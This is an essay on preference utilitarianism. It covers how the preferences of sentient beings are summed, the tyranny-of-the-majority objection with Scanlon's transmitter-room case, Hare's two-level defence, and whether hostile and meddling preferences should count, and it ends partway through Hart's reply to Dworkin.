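# Adding up the preferences of all sentient beings: the tyranny-of-the-majority objection and the problem of past and future preferences

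## What does it mean to add up the preferences of all sentient beings?

According to preference utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total satisfaction of preferences, counting everyone's and giving stronger ones more weight. It is a form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer explains in *Practical Ethics* that consequentialists start with goals instead of moral rules and rate an act by how far it furthers those goals. For the classical utilitarians, beginning with Jeremy Bentham, the goal was happiness, so they considered an act right if it produced more happiness, net of suffering, than any alternative would.

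Singer came to think that goal was a little too narrow. He told Kendall, who interviewed him for *The Sun* magazine, that consequences are good or bad because they fulfill or thwart the preferences of every being the act affects, now or in the future. The two goals usually favor the same act, since nearly every creature that can suffer wants not to. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2006) collects cases where they conflict, such as that of a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. A classical utilitarian has some reason to feed the monk, but because he wants to fast, a preference utilitarian has a reason to leave him alone.

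### Why every sentient being

A being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. In his essay "Equality for Animals", Singer argues that sentience, rather than membership of the human species, should determine whose interests count. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 33 Chapter Summary*, he holds that similar interests deserve equal weight regardless of the race, sex or species of the being that has them, and that a being that cannot suffer has no interests to weigh.

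The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare was more ambitious and tried to derive the whole theory from the meanings of the words "ought" and "I". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held that whoever says "I ought to do this" prescribes the same act for every situation just like the present one, including those in which he occupies somebody else's position. On this view, the word "I" doesn't imply any essence, not even being human, so the speaker has to care on behalf of anyone he might be. Hare allowed that the speaker could even imagine being a stove or a tree, but this would make no difference, because he could not care what happened to him as a stove.

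An example in Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (2009) shows how this is supposed to lead to a sum. A teacher wants to cycle to the office, with strength 4. Two students waiting there want him to drive, with strengths 3 and 2. He imagines being each student, with that student's wants and temperament. Hare thought that if the teacher really knows what he would want in a student's place, he must now want it too, equally strongly, for the case in which he is in that place. The teacher then has three preferences of his own, which he balances as he would any inner conflict. The total for cycling is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so he should drive.

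Rabinowicz credits earlier critics with finding a gap in this argument. The three preferences concern three different situations. If the teacher cycles today, he doesn't frustrate his preference about an imaginary case in which he is one of the students. Requiring a single verdict for all three situations does not close the gap, because his preference of strength 4 is then compared with a 3 in one imaginary case and a 2 in the other, and it outweighs each separately. The philosopher Ingmar Persson proposed that the teacher should pretend not to know which of the three people he is and give each an equal chance. This restores the sum (the expected value of cycling is −1/3), but Rabinowicz objects that premises we only pretend to accept cannot support a conclusion we accept for real. So putting oneself in everyone's place may lead us to consider everyone's preferences, but adding them up needs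 a further premise.

In his own case for the theory, Tomasik offers that premise as an intuition, without further argument. He starts with a universe of stars and empty planets, where nothing matters because nobody is there to care. He then adds one organism, Chris, who cares only about building domino towers, and judges that stacking dominoes is now ethical in some quasi-universal sense. Next he adds Dorothy, who cares only about preventing domino towers, and cares twice as strongly as Chris. Tomasik says her conviction "exists" twice as much, so it deserves twice the consideration and the towers should not be built. Extending this reasoning to any finite number of organisms with finitely strong convictions gives preference utilitarianism.

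Much depends on what "exists" means. Someone could agree that ethics begins to exist when Chris and Dorothy do, but deny that there is any standpoint above the two of them from which their convictions can be added up. Also, two Dorothys, each with convictions as strong as Chris's, would outweigh him exactly as one Dorothy with convictions twice as strong does.

### The sum written out

In symbols, the value of an act *a* is

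V(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ · fᵢⱼ(a)

where *i* runs over all sentient beings and *j* over the preferences of each. The strength of a preference is sᵢⱼ. The term fᵢⱼ(a) equals 1 if the object of the preference comes about when we do *a*, and 0 if it does not. The last ingredient, wᵢ, is the being's moral weight: how much its interests count compared with a human's, which we set at 1. The right act is the one with the highest V.

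For Rabinowicz's teacher, cycling scores 4 and driving scores 3 + 2 = 5. If he also has a dog that wants, with strength 4, to run beside the bicycle, cycling scores 4 + 4w and driving still scores 5. Here w is the dog's moral weight, which nobody in the story can observe. He should cycle if w is above 1/4 and drive if it is below 1/4.

(Scoring a frustrated preference as −1 instead of 0 would change none of this, as long as the same preferences exist whatever the teacher does. It can matter once our acts bring new preferences into existence.)

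The role of the moral weight depends on how we measured the strengths of preferences. If they are already on one scale for all species, Singer's equal consideration requires w = 1 for everybody, and a lower weight for the dog discounts its preferences just because it is a dog. Alternatively, we might rescale each being's preferences so that its worst possible outcome is 0 and its best is 100. Tomasik shows why this is odd by imagining an agent whose only two possible fates are eating 62 cookies and eating 63. On the rescaled measure, the extra cookie counts for the full 100 points, as much as the gap between a fulfilling life and days of torture counts for someone else. He prefers to weight by intensity, which avoids this absurdity but requires us to know the intensities.

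### Whose preferences, how measured, how combined

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) groups the choices involved in adding up preferences under three questions: standing (whose views count), measurement (how we find out what those views are), and aggregation (how we combine them). Baum was writing for designers of AI systems meant to act on society's combined views, but he says the questions arise for any way of making a group decision from individual ones. Someone has to answer them before the process starts, as men did on standing when they first voted to give women in the United States the vote.

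Preference utilitarianism counts the preferences of every sentient being, but this rule is difficult to apply. Tomasik describes a preference as wanting the world to be in one state rather than another. An animal out in the rain has a system in its brain that represents being indoors as better. A mouse in pain presumably never thinks "I wish this would stop", yet the pain matters to the mouse, and Tomasik counts its preference as real though implicit. A thermostat also pushes the world towards one state rather than another, and he is prepared to give it some minute weight, though he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than let one mouse shiver for thirty seconds. A sum restricted to sentient beings gives the thermostat no weight, because no outcome feels good or bad to it.

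Measuring preferences is harder. Cows and frogs cannot fill in questionnaires, as Baum points out, and although we can watch their behaviour or scan their brains, we must make sweeping assumptions to infer what they want. Suppose a hen will push open a heavy door to reach straw but not to reach a perch. We then know that she wants straw more than a perch, but not whether she wants it more than the farmer wants to save the cost of the straw, which we need to know to add up their preferences.

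Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain why this is a special problem for theories built on preferences, even before animals are included. Such a theory has only a separate ranking of outcomes for each person. We can turn a ranking into numbers by looking at which gambles the person would accept, but the zero point and the size of the unit remain arbitrary. Doubling every number for Rabinowicz's teacher leaves his ranking unchanged, but it makes cycling win by 8 to 5. A theorist of happiness can at least appeal to similarities between brain states to compare people.

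Some comparisons are nevertheless hard to deny. In Greaves and Lederman's example, a donor who gives up $5 to provide a child with a mosquito net in a malarial region surely loses less than the child can expect to gain. The economist John Harsanyi, who also proved a theorem in support of weighted sums, hoped to ground such judgements in "extended" preferences about whose life to have, such as preferring to be Makena and eat meat over being Laurence and eating fish. Greaves and Lederman conclude that this plan fails because, depending on how one develops it, it overrides people's preferences about their own lives, leaves a great many comparisons unsettled, or has other odd commitments. The plan looks even worse across species, since a hen has no preferences about being a farmer, and a farmer can only guess what being a hen is like.

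Simpler measures have their own biases. Willingness to pay favours the rich, Tomasik notes, and bargaining power gives animals, babies and the unborn only what the powerful choose to give them. It seems that we can trust the sum when preferences differ enormously in strength, but that when the differences are small, particularly between species, whoever chooses the scale has a good deal of control over the answer.

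Aggregating preferences would be a problem even if we could measure them perfectly. Baum repeats the Marquis de Condorcet's paradox, in which three voters rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so counting votes produces no winner. Adding up the strengths of preferences has the advantage of avoiding this cycle, but it requires the disputed comparisons between individuals discussed above.

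### Satisfaction that nobody feels

For most preference utilitarians, a preference is satisfied when what its holder wants actually happens, whether or not the holder feels satisfied. Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, follows the philosopher Richard Brandt in saying that a desire is fulfilled when the desired event occurs. If someone wants the rhinoceros to survive and poachers kill the last one, the preference fails at that moment, even if the person never hears the news and their conscious life goes on unchanged. Tomasik gives a more everyday example. If you read your friend's private diary while she is in the shower, you go against her preference whether or not she ever finds out.

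The rival view places the value in the pleasure people take in seeing their preferences fulfilled. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects, first, that he wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he will know that they are, and the rival view gives that wish no value beyond whatever pleasure he gets. Second, if pleasure is what counts, it is hard to see why pleasure from other sources should not count too, and anyone who accepts that is no longer a preference utilitarian. Singer eventually gave up preference utilitarianism, and Tomasik reports that Singer is now closer to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick and believes that only consciously experienced events matter. Tomasik himself has tentatively moved in the opposite direction. A helper who cared only about making him happy would wipe his mind of concern for suffering and fill him with drugs, and he does not want that.

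If a preference can be satisfied without its holder feeling anything, it is hard to see why the holder must still have the preference, or even be alive. Hare introduced labels for when a preference is held and what time it is about. A now-for-now preference is one I hold now about now, such as wanting to get out of the rain. A now-for-then preference is one I hold now about another time, such as wanting my doctor to tell me the truth at tomorrow's appointment. What I will want tomorrow about tomorrow is a then-for-then preference, and it may conflict with what I want today for tomorrow. Once tomorrow arrives, today's preference about it becomes what Rønnow-Rasmussen calls a past-for-now preference.

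Hare did not settle which of these preferences belong in the sum. Mane Hajdin's *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory* (1990) quotes in its notes a requirement from Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) that our overriding preference should always be to maximise the satisfaction of now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. This requirement neutralises now-for-then preferences, and Hajdin remarks that it can easily look ad hoc. Yet Hare also wrote in *Moral Thinking*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that he still believed a full account would give weight to all preferences. The distinctions between kinds of preference also matter for animals. Singer denied that animals with no sense of themselves as existing over time have a preference against dying. Tomasik asks why we should not count a mouse's implicit preference against dying if we count its implicit preferences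 elsewhere.

### The two objections

Critics say that such a sum permits majority tyranny, the sacrifice of a smaller group's vital interests because a larger group prefers it. Alexis de Tocqueville made the phrase "tyranny of the majority" famous in *Democracy in America* (1835), where he worried that a citizen wronged by the majority has nobody to appeal to, since the majority controls both public opinion and the legislature. John Stuart Mill, himself a utilitarian, extended the idea in *On Liberty* (1859) to the pressure of prevailing opinion, which can crush a person without any law. Baum applies the phrase to the rule "one individual, one vote". Preference utilitarians instead weight preferences by strength, which helps a minority that cares intensely, but only up to a point. Suppose one being wants to stay alive with strength 100, and 101 others of equal moral weight each want, with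 strength 1, something that requires its death. The sum favors the others by 101 to 100, so the one dies, and it makes no difference to the sum that the whole loss falls on a single being.

The other objection is that the formula doesn't specify when the preferences must be held. People give up preferences they once held strongly, they die with wishes about what should happen afterwards, and people not yet born will have preferences about the world we leave them (some of those people, and some of those preferences, will exist only if we act in a certain way). Our actions can satisfy or frustrate any of these preferences that concern the present or the future. If they all count, a living person's preferences may have to give way to those of someone who has died, or to ones she herself no longer holds. If none count, a promise made to a dying person has no weight of its own, and neither do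 the preferences of people born in the next century. Critics doubt that preference utilitarians have a principled way to count some of these preferences and not others. The choice also affects the objection about majorities, because the dead and the unborn may greatly outnumber the living, so whether they count can determine who is in the majority.

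## Does adding up preferences let a majority sacrifice a minority?

Adding up preferences lets a majority sacrifice a minority if the majority is large enough, but it protects minorities a good deal better than voting does. Suppose 60 people in a town want a new policy, each with strength 1, and 40 oppose it, each with strength 2. The policy would pass a vote by 60 to 40, but it fails if we add up the preferences, because 60 − 80 = −20.

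Both procedures treat people equally in one respect. In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz (2024) calls this anonymity, a term from social choice theory, the study of how individual votes combine into collective choices. A rule is anonymous if the result stays the same whenever people merely swap preferences. Majority rule is anonymous, and so is the sum as long as everyone has the same moral weight. But as Muñoz notes, majority rule gives no priority to people with more at stake. A man who would lose his house gets one vote, the same as a neighbour who would find the building work annoying.

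How much weighting preferences by strength helps a minority depends on the minority's size. If M people are on one side and m on the other, the smaller group wins when its members care, on average, more than M/m times as strongly. With 60 against 40, that means more than one and a half times as strongly, and with 999 against 1, more than 999 times. Suppose 1,000 people gain 1 each from something that costs one person 500. It would win a vote by 1,000 to 1, and the sum is also positive, since 1,000 − 500 = 500. If the victim loses 5,000 instead, the sum is negative, but it becomes positive again once more than 5,000 people gain 1 each. Any finite loss L is outweighed once more than L/g people each gain g, however small g is.

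### The man in the transmitter room

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example of sacrificing one person for a majority in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), in a passage that Bertram quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Electrical equipment has fallen on the arm of a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. We can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, during a World Cup match with an hour left that many people are watching. His injury will not get worse if we wait. Scanlon thinks we should free him now, however many people are watching.

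For a preference utilitarian, the answer depends on the number of viewers. Suppose Jones's preference to avoid the hour of shocks has strength 1,000,000, and each viewer's preference to see the next fifteen minutes has strength 1. On this view, we should free him if there are fewer than a million viewers and leave him there if there are more.

Nobody in this story wishes Jones any harm. Tocqueville's majority had an opinion about the citizen it wronged, but most of these viewers have never heard of Jones and just want to watch football. Leaving hostile preferences out of the sum would therefore not help him.

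A commenter in *Moral categories and consequentialism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, usefully points out that the case challenges the assumption that enough small satisfactions can together outweigh Jones's agony, not consequentialism as such. A consequentialist can still think the outcome in which Jones goes free is better. Scanlon would rather compare complaints one at a time. No single viewer could claim that fifteen minutes of football matters as much to her as an hour of electric shocks does to Jones, and on this approach a group of viewers can't claim it either.

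It is less clear how many people share Scanlon's judgement. Bertram, who posted the passage on the blog Crooked Timber during the 2006 World Cup, could imagine some members of the Harvard philosophy department freeing Jones at once, but thought the example failed as an appeal to common moral convictions. (He may have been joking, as most of the people who replied to him were.) One commenter suggested more seriously that we would be rescuing Jones from a harm while only denying the viewers a benefit, so our reaction might just show that preventing harm is more important. To test this, suppose that turning off the transmitter gives each viewer a mild headache instead of making her miss some football. Anyone who would still free Jones, whatever the number of headaches, must have some other reason.

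### Does the sum ignore the difference between people?

John Rawls proposed a reason in *A Theory of Justice* (1971): "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." It makes sense for one person to accept a loss now for a bigger gain later, for example by going to the dentist. According to Rawls, utilitarians extend this way of choosing to a whole society, as if it were a single person. But the dental patient gets the later benefit himself, whereas Jones endures the shocks so that other people can watch the football. Robert Nozick (1974) added that the victim has only one life, and that he gets no greater good in return for his sacrifice.

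Under the formula, a loss of 500 to one person lowers the total as much as a loss of 1 to each of 500 people, which is the feature that troubled Rawls.

Hare still found the charge baffling. In an exchange with J. L. Mackie, who wanted to base morality on individual rights, he wrote that no utilitarian has ever denied that people are distinct and have separate interests (*Utility and Rights*, Frey 1984). Being concerned for someone means seeking their good, so being equally concerned for everybody means seeking everybody's good equally. He took this to mean giving equal weight to equal preferences. A judge who tries to be fair to both parties in a lawsuit is not treating them as one person.

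Mackie had also argued that even someone planning only his own life might refuse to let any long stretch of it be too miserable, whatever satisfactions he could have at other times. Hare answered that, for such a person, the satisfactions do not make up for the misery, and a correct weighing would already reflect this. We could say the same about Jones. If no amount of football seems to make up for the shocks, perhaps we have given the shocks too little weight. But whatever finite weight we give them, a large enough audience will still outweigh him.

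Muñoz's work on equality exposes a different weakness in Hare's argument. Suppose we can save either Al or both Bob and Cait from death. Derek Parfit (1978) held that we give each of them equal weight by saving the two. John Taurek (1977) thought we may save either, and that a policy of always saving more people would not show equal concern for each. Muñoz likens Taurek's view to a rule of unanimity, which gives every voter a veto, and points out that such a rule is just as anonymous as majority rule. Equal concern seems to be compatible both with adding people up and with refusing to, so Hare needs some further reason for adding. (Vetoes have a drawback of their own, which Muñoz lists among the standard objections: they create a tyranny of the minority.)

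A related worry is that the sum treats people as replaceable. As Frey describes it, if only the total amount of pleasure matters, then people matter as containers for it, and one container is as good as another. Richard Chappell replies in "Value Receptacles" (2015) that we can weigh two things against each other without thinking them interchangeable. Someone with enough antivenom for only one of two poison victims should feel torn between them, rather than indifferent as she would be between a $20 bill and two tens. This seems right about how a decent utilitarian would feel about Jones, but it doesn't change how long he would be left in the transmitter room.

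Critics cannot say that nobody should ever bear an uncompensated loss for the benefit of others. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer point out that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts such losses. Rawls accepted them too, since his theory often requires sacrifices from the wealthy. But these taxes help people who are worse off than the taxpayers, whereas Jones is worse off than any of the viewers. The objection that survives is therefore narrower than Rawls's slogan. It is that a great many satisfactions that matter little to the people who have them can outweigh one person's agony.

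### Strong preferences and scarce resources

The simplest defence of the sum is that it will hardly ever favour sacrificing a minority, because people care far more about staying alive, avoiding torture and keeping their homes than others care about the small gains on offer. If someone's wish to stay alive is a million times as strong as anyone's wish for a slightly cheaper bus fare, the sum will come out against killing him to save a town of 50,000 people money on fares, though a vote might allow it. For small and medium-sized groups, this may be all the protection anyone needs. But the strength of one being's preferences has some limit, while the number of beings on the other side may not.

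Defenders can add that extra resources benefit people less the more they already have. Suppose people's satisfaction equals the square root of their wealth. A poor man with 100 units has a satisfaction of 10, and ten rich people with 10,000 units each have a satisfaction of 100 each. If the rich take everything the poor man has and share it equally, he loses 10. Each of them rises from 100 to about 100.05, so together they gain about 0.5. His loss is about twenty times their combined gain, so adding up preferences counts against the theft.

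It would do so even if there were a million rich people, because each would get a smaller share of the same 100 units and their combined gain would still be about 0.5. When the majority wants to divide up something a minority owns, a larger majority does not strengthen the case for taking it.

Adding up small losses can also protect the poor when they are the majority. If we took a dollar from each of a billion poor people and gave a billion dollars to someone already wealthy, no one would lose much, and we could see how bad the policy was only by adding the losses together. A theory that never adds up small losses has trouble explaining what is wrong with the policy.

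A television broadcast can gain viewers without leaving less for the others, unlike a pile of money that has to be divided. Each new viewer therefore adds a full unit to the case for leaving Jones where he is. The same is true of any benefit that many people can enjoy at once, such as a safer city or a new medicine.

The argument from diminishing gains can even work against a minority. Say a man has a disability that means he gets half as much satisfaction as his neighbour from any given amount of money. If they have 100 units to share, and satisfaction again goes with the square root of the amount, total satisfaction is highest when he gets 20 and the neighbour gets 80. He gets the smaller share because of the same disability that already made him worse off.

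### Rights as a means to satisfaction

Mill admitted in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the idea of justice had always been one of the strongest obstacles to accepting utility as the test of right and wrong. He tried to remove that obstacle in the chapter *On the Connection between Justice and Utility*. He wrote that to have a right is to have something society ought to protect for you, and that the only reason he could give for this protection was general utility. He thought this reason was so powerful because the interest at stake is security.

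Mill's idea can be applied to the earlier example, in which 1,000 people gained 1 each and one person lost 500, leaving a surplus of 500. If the sacrifice makes all 1,001 people afraid of being next, and the fear leaves each of them worse off by 1, the surplus becomes a deficit of 501. A town that gave everyone a right against such treatment would therefore have a higher total.

But people cannot fear something they never find out about. Opponents of utilitarianism therefore imagine a sheriff who hangs an innocent man, with good results, knowing that nobody will ever discover the truth. Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, answers this example without appealing to fear, by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles, such as not killing innocent people, which we learned as children and feel bad about breaking. At the critical level,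 we choose which principles to teach, and decide between them when they conflict, by asking what would be best overall for everyone affected.

An "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses could think critically all the time and would need no rules. A "prole", a name Hare took from George Orwell, could only follow principles that he got from other people. We are all a bit of both. We rarely have the time or information for critical thinking, and we are prone to "cook" our calculations in our own favour. We therefore do best to adopt principles that bring our actions as close as possible to an archangel's, and to stick to those principles.

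Hare compares choosing such principles to deciding whether to wear a seat belt. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 percent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 percent, it would be silly to stop wearing them because of the 5 percent. In the same way, we should judge a principle by the cases we are likely to meet. A sheriff who thinks that hanging an innocent person would do good and never be discovered is probably mistaken, so we want sheriffs who would be horrified at the thought. Hare says the example works so well on readers because they have rightly learned to recoil from killing the innocent, though nobody designed that reaction for the situation in the example.

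Rights enter at the intuitive level, and they can protect people whom a case-by-case sum would not. In his reply to Mackie, Hare imagines a man, Tom, who is consumed with desire for Ann. She has only a marginal preference for not indulging him just now. By strength alone, Tom's preference would win. Hare says that Ann has a right to refuse, because a society that accepts such rights serves everyone's interests, in sum, better than any other. (The example understates what is at stake for Ann, whose wish not to be forced is surely much stronger than her wish not to have sex that day.)

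Hare took the same approach to slavery in a 1979 article. *Slaves and Citizens*, a 1985 paper in the journal *Philosophy*, summarises his example. In the imaginary land of Juba, a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for the good of all and uses no cruel punishments. The citizens of the neighbouring island of Camaica are free but so poor that they regularly try to become slaves in Juba. Hare accepted that it would be right not to abolish slavery in such a place. He thought real slavery was wrong because human nature makes masters unlikely to treat slaves humanely, and their power would gradually corrupt them. Because Juba's slaves are better off than their free neighbours, the example is an easier case for a utilitarian than one in which a few slaves suffer so that many others can live well.

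In those harder cases, Hare has to rely on the facts, and there are some general reasons to expect the facts to support him. A commenter gave one in *Slavery and Utilitarianism* (natcphd, 2013), a forum thread that a doctoral student started in order to criticise Hare. If an owner gained more from a slave's labour than the slave lost by doing it, the owner could pay for it, so the use of force suggests that the slave loses more than the owner gains. This seems plausible for ordinary work but less convincing for the other things slaveholders wanted. The student replied by quoting Mill, who wrote in 1862 that supporters of slavery valued it far more for the power and prestige it gave them than for what the slaves produced. It is hard to see what wage would persuade someone to belong to a permanent underclass, and a preference utilitarian would still have to count the slaveholders' desire to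 have one. Another commenter asked whether slavery would become acceptable if ideology, drugs or surgery made the slaves happy, which is an awkward question for a preference utilitarian who goes by the preferences people actually have.

The main difficulty with Hare's two levels is that the archangel would still hang the innocent man. Hare says that the right thing to do, in general or on a particular occasion, is what the archangel would pronounce. He explains why good people should hate the idea of such a hanging and should almost never carry one out. But his theory still implies that the hanging is right when it really would produce the greatest satisfaction, and the critics denied this.

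There is also a practical question about who gets to think critically, and when. Hare declines to answer it because he thinks it is not a philosophical question, and says each of us must judge how far to trust himself to play the archangel. That might be good advice for someone deciding whether to lie. But when the issue is whether to override a minority's rights, the people who judge themselves fit to decide will often belong to the majority, which has the most reason to distort the calculation in its own favor. Mackie concluded that rights should replace utility at the critical level as well.

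### Can we trust intuitions about large numbers?

Other utilitarians think Jones's supporters are making a mistake about numbers. Psychologists have found that people are insensitive to scope, meaning their reactions hardly change as the number affected goes up. We feel much the same about a million television viewers as about a billion, a thousand times as many. If that is why we think no audience could ever be large enough, our conviction reflects the limits of our imagination more than the merits of Jones's case.

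Parfit offered an argument that does not require us to imagine large numbers. In "Justifiability to Each Person" (2003) he considered the principle that we ought to give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people another minute. The principle sounds reasonable, but a community that follows it can deprive every member of a year of life. Suppose a community of just over a million people makes this choice once for each member. If it chooses the year every time, each member gains one year. If it chooses the minutes every time, each member gains about a million minutes, which is about two years because a year has about half a million minutes.

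We can do the same with the transmitter room. Suppose 10,001 football fans each take one turn in Jones's place. If we always free the victim at once, every fan misses fifteen minutes of football on 10,000 occasions, or 2,500 hours in all. If we always wait, every fan misses none of that football but endures one hour of shocks. A very devoted fan might prefer that we always wait.

It does not follow that we should leave Jones there when the accident happens only once. In the repeated version, each fan who suffers the shocks also gets the 2,500 hours of football, so he is like the patient at the dentist, and Rawls and Nozick had no objection to trade-offs within one life. To extend this to the single case, a utilitarian can say that giving everyone a minute is worth the same each time, whether we do it once or a million times. This is true if the value of an outcome is the sum of what it is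 worth to each person, but that is the claim in dispute.

The appeal to scope insensitivity has problems too. Some people side with Jones because they compare his complaint with each viewer's in turn. They think the number of viewers is irrelevant, so a failure to imagine a billion people doesn't explain their judgement. Besides, most of us are no better at imagining an hour of severe electric shocks than at imagining a billion people, and underestimating the shocks would bias us against Jones. So the psychology is a reason to be less confident about cases with enormous numbers, but we can't infer from it which way to correct our judgement.

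### Protection without a guarantee

All of these defences rely on facts that could have been different. Frey makes this point about killing. Classical utilitarians object to killing largely because of its effects on other people, such as fear and grief. Killing usually has such effects, but in a particular case it might not, and if the effects on others are good enough, they become a reason to kill. Preference utilitarians have a somewhat better answer, because they count the victim's own wish to go on living directly against killing him, but other preferences can still outweigh that wish.

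Hare did not see this as an embarrassment. In a passage that natcphd quotes from the slavery article, he wrote that utilitarianism "is exposed to the facts", and that a utilitarian has to show from history and observation that slavery produces misery. A believer in natural rights can condemn slavery without this evidence. Hare thought that if the facts really were as they are in Juba, we ought to change our minds.

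Hare also doubted that anyone else could offer a real guarantee. Rights conflict, so at least some of them must give way, and Mackie himself described his basic rights as holding only *prima facie*, meaning that other considerations can override them. Hare took an example from the film *The Cruel Sea*. The commander of a warship can destroy an enemy submarine only by dropping depth charges among shipwrecked sailors in the water. If he holds back, the submarine will escape to sink more ships and kill more people, so he drops the charges, in anguish. A rule that guaranteed the safety of the men in the water would leave the submarine free to kill people on other ships.

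This is a good argument against absolute rights, but it does less for the plain sum than Hare suggests. In the film the commander weighs lives against lives. Someone could think that he was right to drop the charges and still deny that any amount of football is worth an hour of torture, since a right can give way to other people's vital interests without giving way to their entertainment. (Limited aggregation, on which smaller claims can add up against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in strength, is an attempt to build this thought into a rule.)

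A defender of adding up preferences might still hope that the problem will never arise in practice. Roughly eight billion people are alive, so if Jones's hour of shocks matters more than eight billion times as much as fifteen minutes of football does to any viewer, no audience on Earth could outweigh him, and we should always turn off the transmitter. But his safety would then depend on the size of the world's population, which seems to critics like the wrong reason for letting him out.

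## Should hostile and meddling preferences be counted?

Nobody in the transmitter room story wished Jones harm, but some majorities do wish harm on a minority. Suppose 510 people each have a preference of strength 1 for harming the 49 members of a minority, and would gain nothing else from it. Each member of the minority has a preference of strength 10 against it. If we count every preference, the harm goes ahead by 510 to 490. If we leave out the hostile preferences, it is rejected by 490 to 0.

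People do have such preferences. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic experiments, such as money-burning games, in which people accept a loss to make others worse off, and not as punishment for breaking a rule. The motive looks more like spite or envy.

Meddling preferences are milder than hostile ones. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, describe a Mr A who does not want to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. He may wish her no harm and think he is protecting her. If his preference about her reading has strength 6 and her wish to read has strength 5, total preference satisfaction is higher if she does not read the book. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences about what other people have or do "external", and preferences about what one has or does oneself "personal". Hostile and meddling preferences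 are both external, but so is a wish that a stranger should recover from an illness.

There is a strong case for ignoring Mr A. Dworkin reports in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* that in 1979 a British committee on obscenity, chaired by Bernard Williams, considered whether the law should count people's distress at the mere thought of what others do. The committee decided that it should not, because a society that coerced people on that basis would leave them no real liberty.

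Ignoring meddling preferences can, however, lead to an outcome that everyone involved likes less than another available one. Amartya Sen showed this in 1970 with an example about a prude, a less inhibited man and one copy of a racy novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread. If we count only what each wants for himself, the prude declines and the other man reads the novel, even though both would have preferred the prude to read it. This still seems better than letting our neighbours' preferences decide what we read.

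### Harsanyi's exclusion

Harsanyi believed that the ultimate test of what is good for someone is what that person wants. But in an essay that Sen and Williams reprint, he filters people's wants twice before adding them up. He first replaces their actual preferences with their "true" ones, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were calm enough to choose well. This step alone would remove some hostile preferences. A man who wants his neighbours driven out because he thinks they poison wells would presumably stop wanting it if he knew they don't.

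Harsanyi thought some malice might survive this correction, so he also excludes all clearly antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that our duties to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. In his view, a spiteful person is still a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded from it and should not count when we work out what is best for society.

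J. J. C. Smart, whom Harsanyi cites as taking the contrary view, imagined in 1961 a universe with only one sentient being. The being falsely believes that others exist and are in torment, and this delights him. Smart judged this universe better than one in which the same being has the same false belief but is sorrowful, because in the first he is happy and there is nobody to hurt.

Smart's argument is a good one for counting a sadist's pleasure, but it does not carry over to his preferences. The deluded sadist in Smart's universe enjoys believing that others are in torment, but nobody is, so his preference is not satisfied. Satisfying a hostile preference requires a real victim, so we can never consider its satisfaction apart from the harm, whereas Smart could consider the pleasure on its own.

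Sen and Williams think the difficulty is saying what makes a preference antisocial. Getting in the way of someone else's preference is presumably not enough, or we would have to exclude the preferences of everybody who competes for a job. Referring negatively to what other people want is not enough either, because many moral attitudes do that, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy. Sen and Williams conclude that no formal feature picks out the preferences Harsanyi wants to remove, and that he is relying on a simple moral standard.

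Excluding hostile preferences is awkward for Harsanyi. Preference utilitarianism was attractive because it let us take people's wants as they are and add them up to find out what is right. If we have to know that envy is bad before we start adding, some of the ethics doesn't come from the sum. It is also unclear where the filtering should stop. Harsanyi already discounts preferences that rest on confused thinking, and many utilitarians regard other moral outlooks as confused. Sen and Williams point out that, on this reasoning, nothing that people want because of a non-utilitarian morality would count.

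Harsanyi could reply that the sum was never morally neutral. Giving everyone equal weight is already a moral commitment, and if goodwill is the reason for it, goodwill can also be a reason to exclude hostile preferences. This reply seems to clear him of inconsistency, but it gives up the simpler idea that it is good for people to get what they want. It also leaves hard cases unresolved. For example, a woman whose attacker went free may want him to suffer because she resents him, and Harsanyi lists resentment among the motives that disqualify a preference.

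### Do external preferences count some people twice?

Dworkin meant his argument for exclusion, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), to avoid this kind of moral judgement. He imagined a community choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes, and others because they think the theatre is immoral. If we count the admirers' preferences, Dworkin argued, each swimmer benefits both from his own preference and from someone else's preference that he get what he wants, which is "a form of double counting". If we count the moralists' preferences, the actors and their audience lose because other people have a low opinion of their pleasures. He thought the sum fails to treat people as equals in both cases.

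Suppose there are 100 swimmers and 120 theatregoers, each with a preference of strength 1. The theatre wins by 120 to 100. If we add 50 admirers of athletes, the pool wins by 150 to 120.

H. L. A. Hart denied that counting these preferences counts anyone twice. In "Between Utility and Rights" (1979; reprinted in Nino 1992, *Rights*), he says that double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. He argues that a swimmer and the neighbour who supports him each count once, and that ignoring the neighbour would be "undercounting". Hart adds that the charge makes even less sense for hostile preferences, because they need not support anyone's personal preference.

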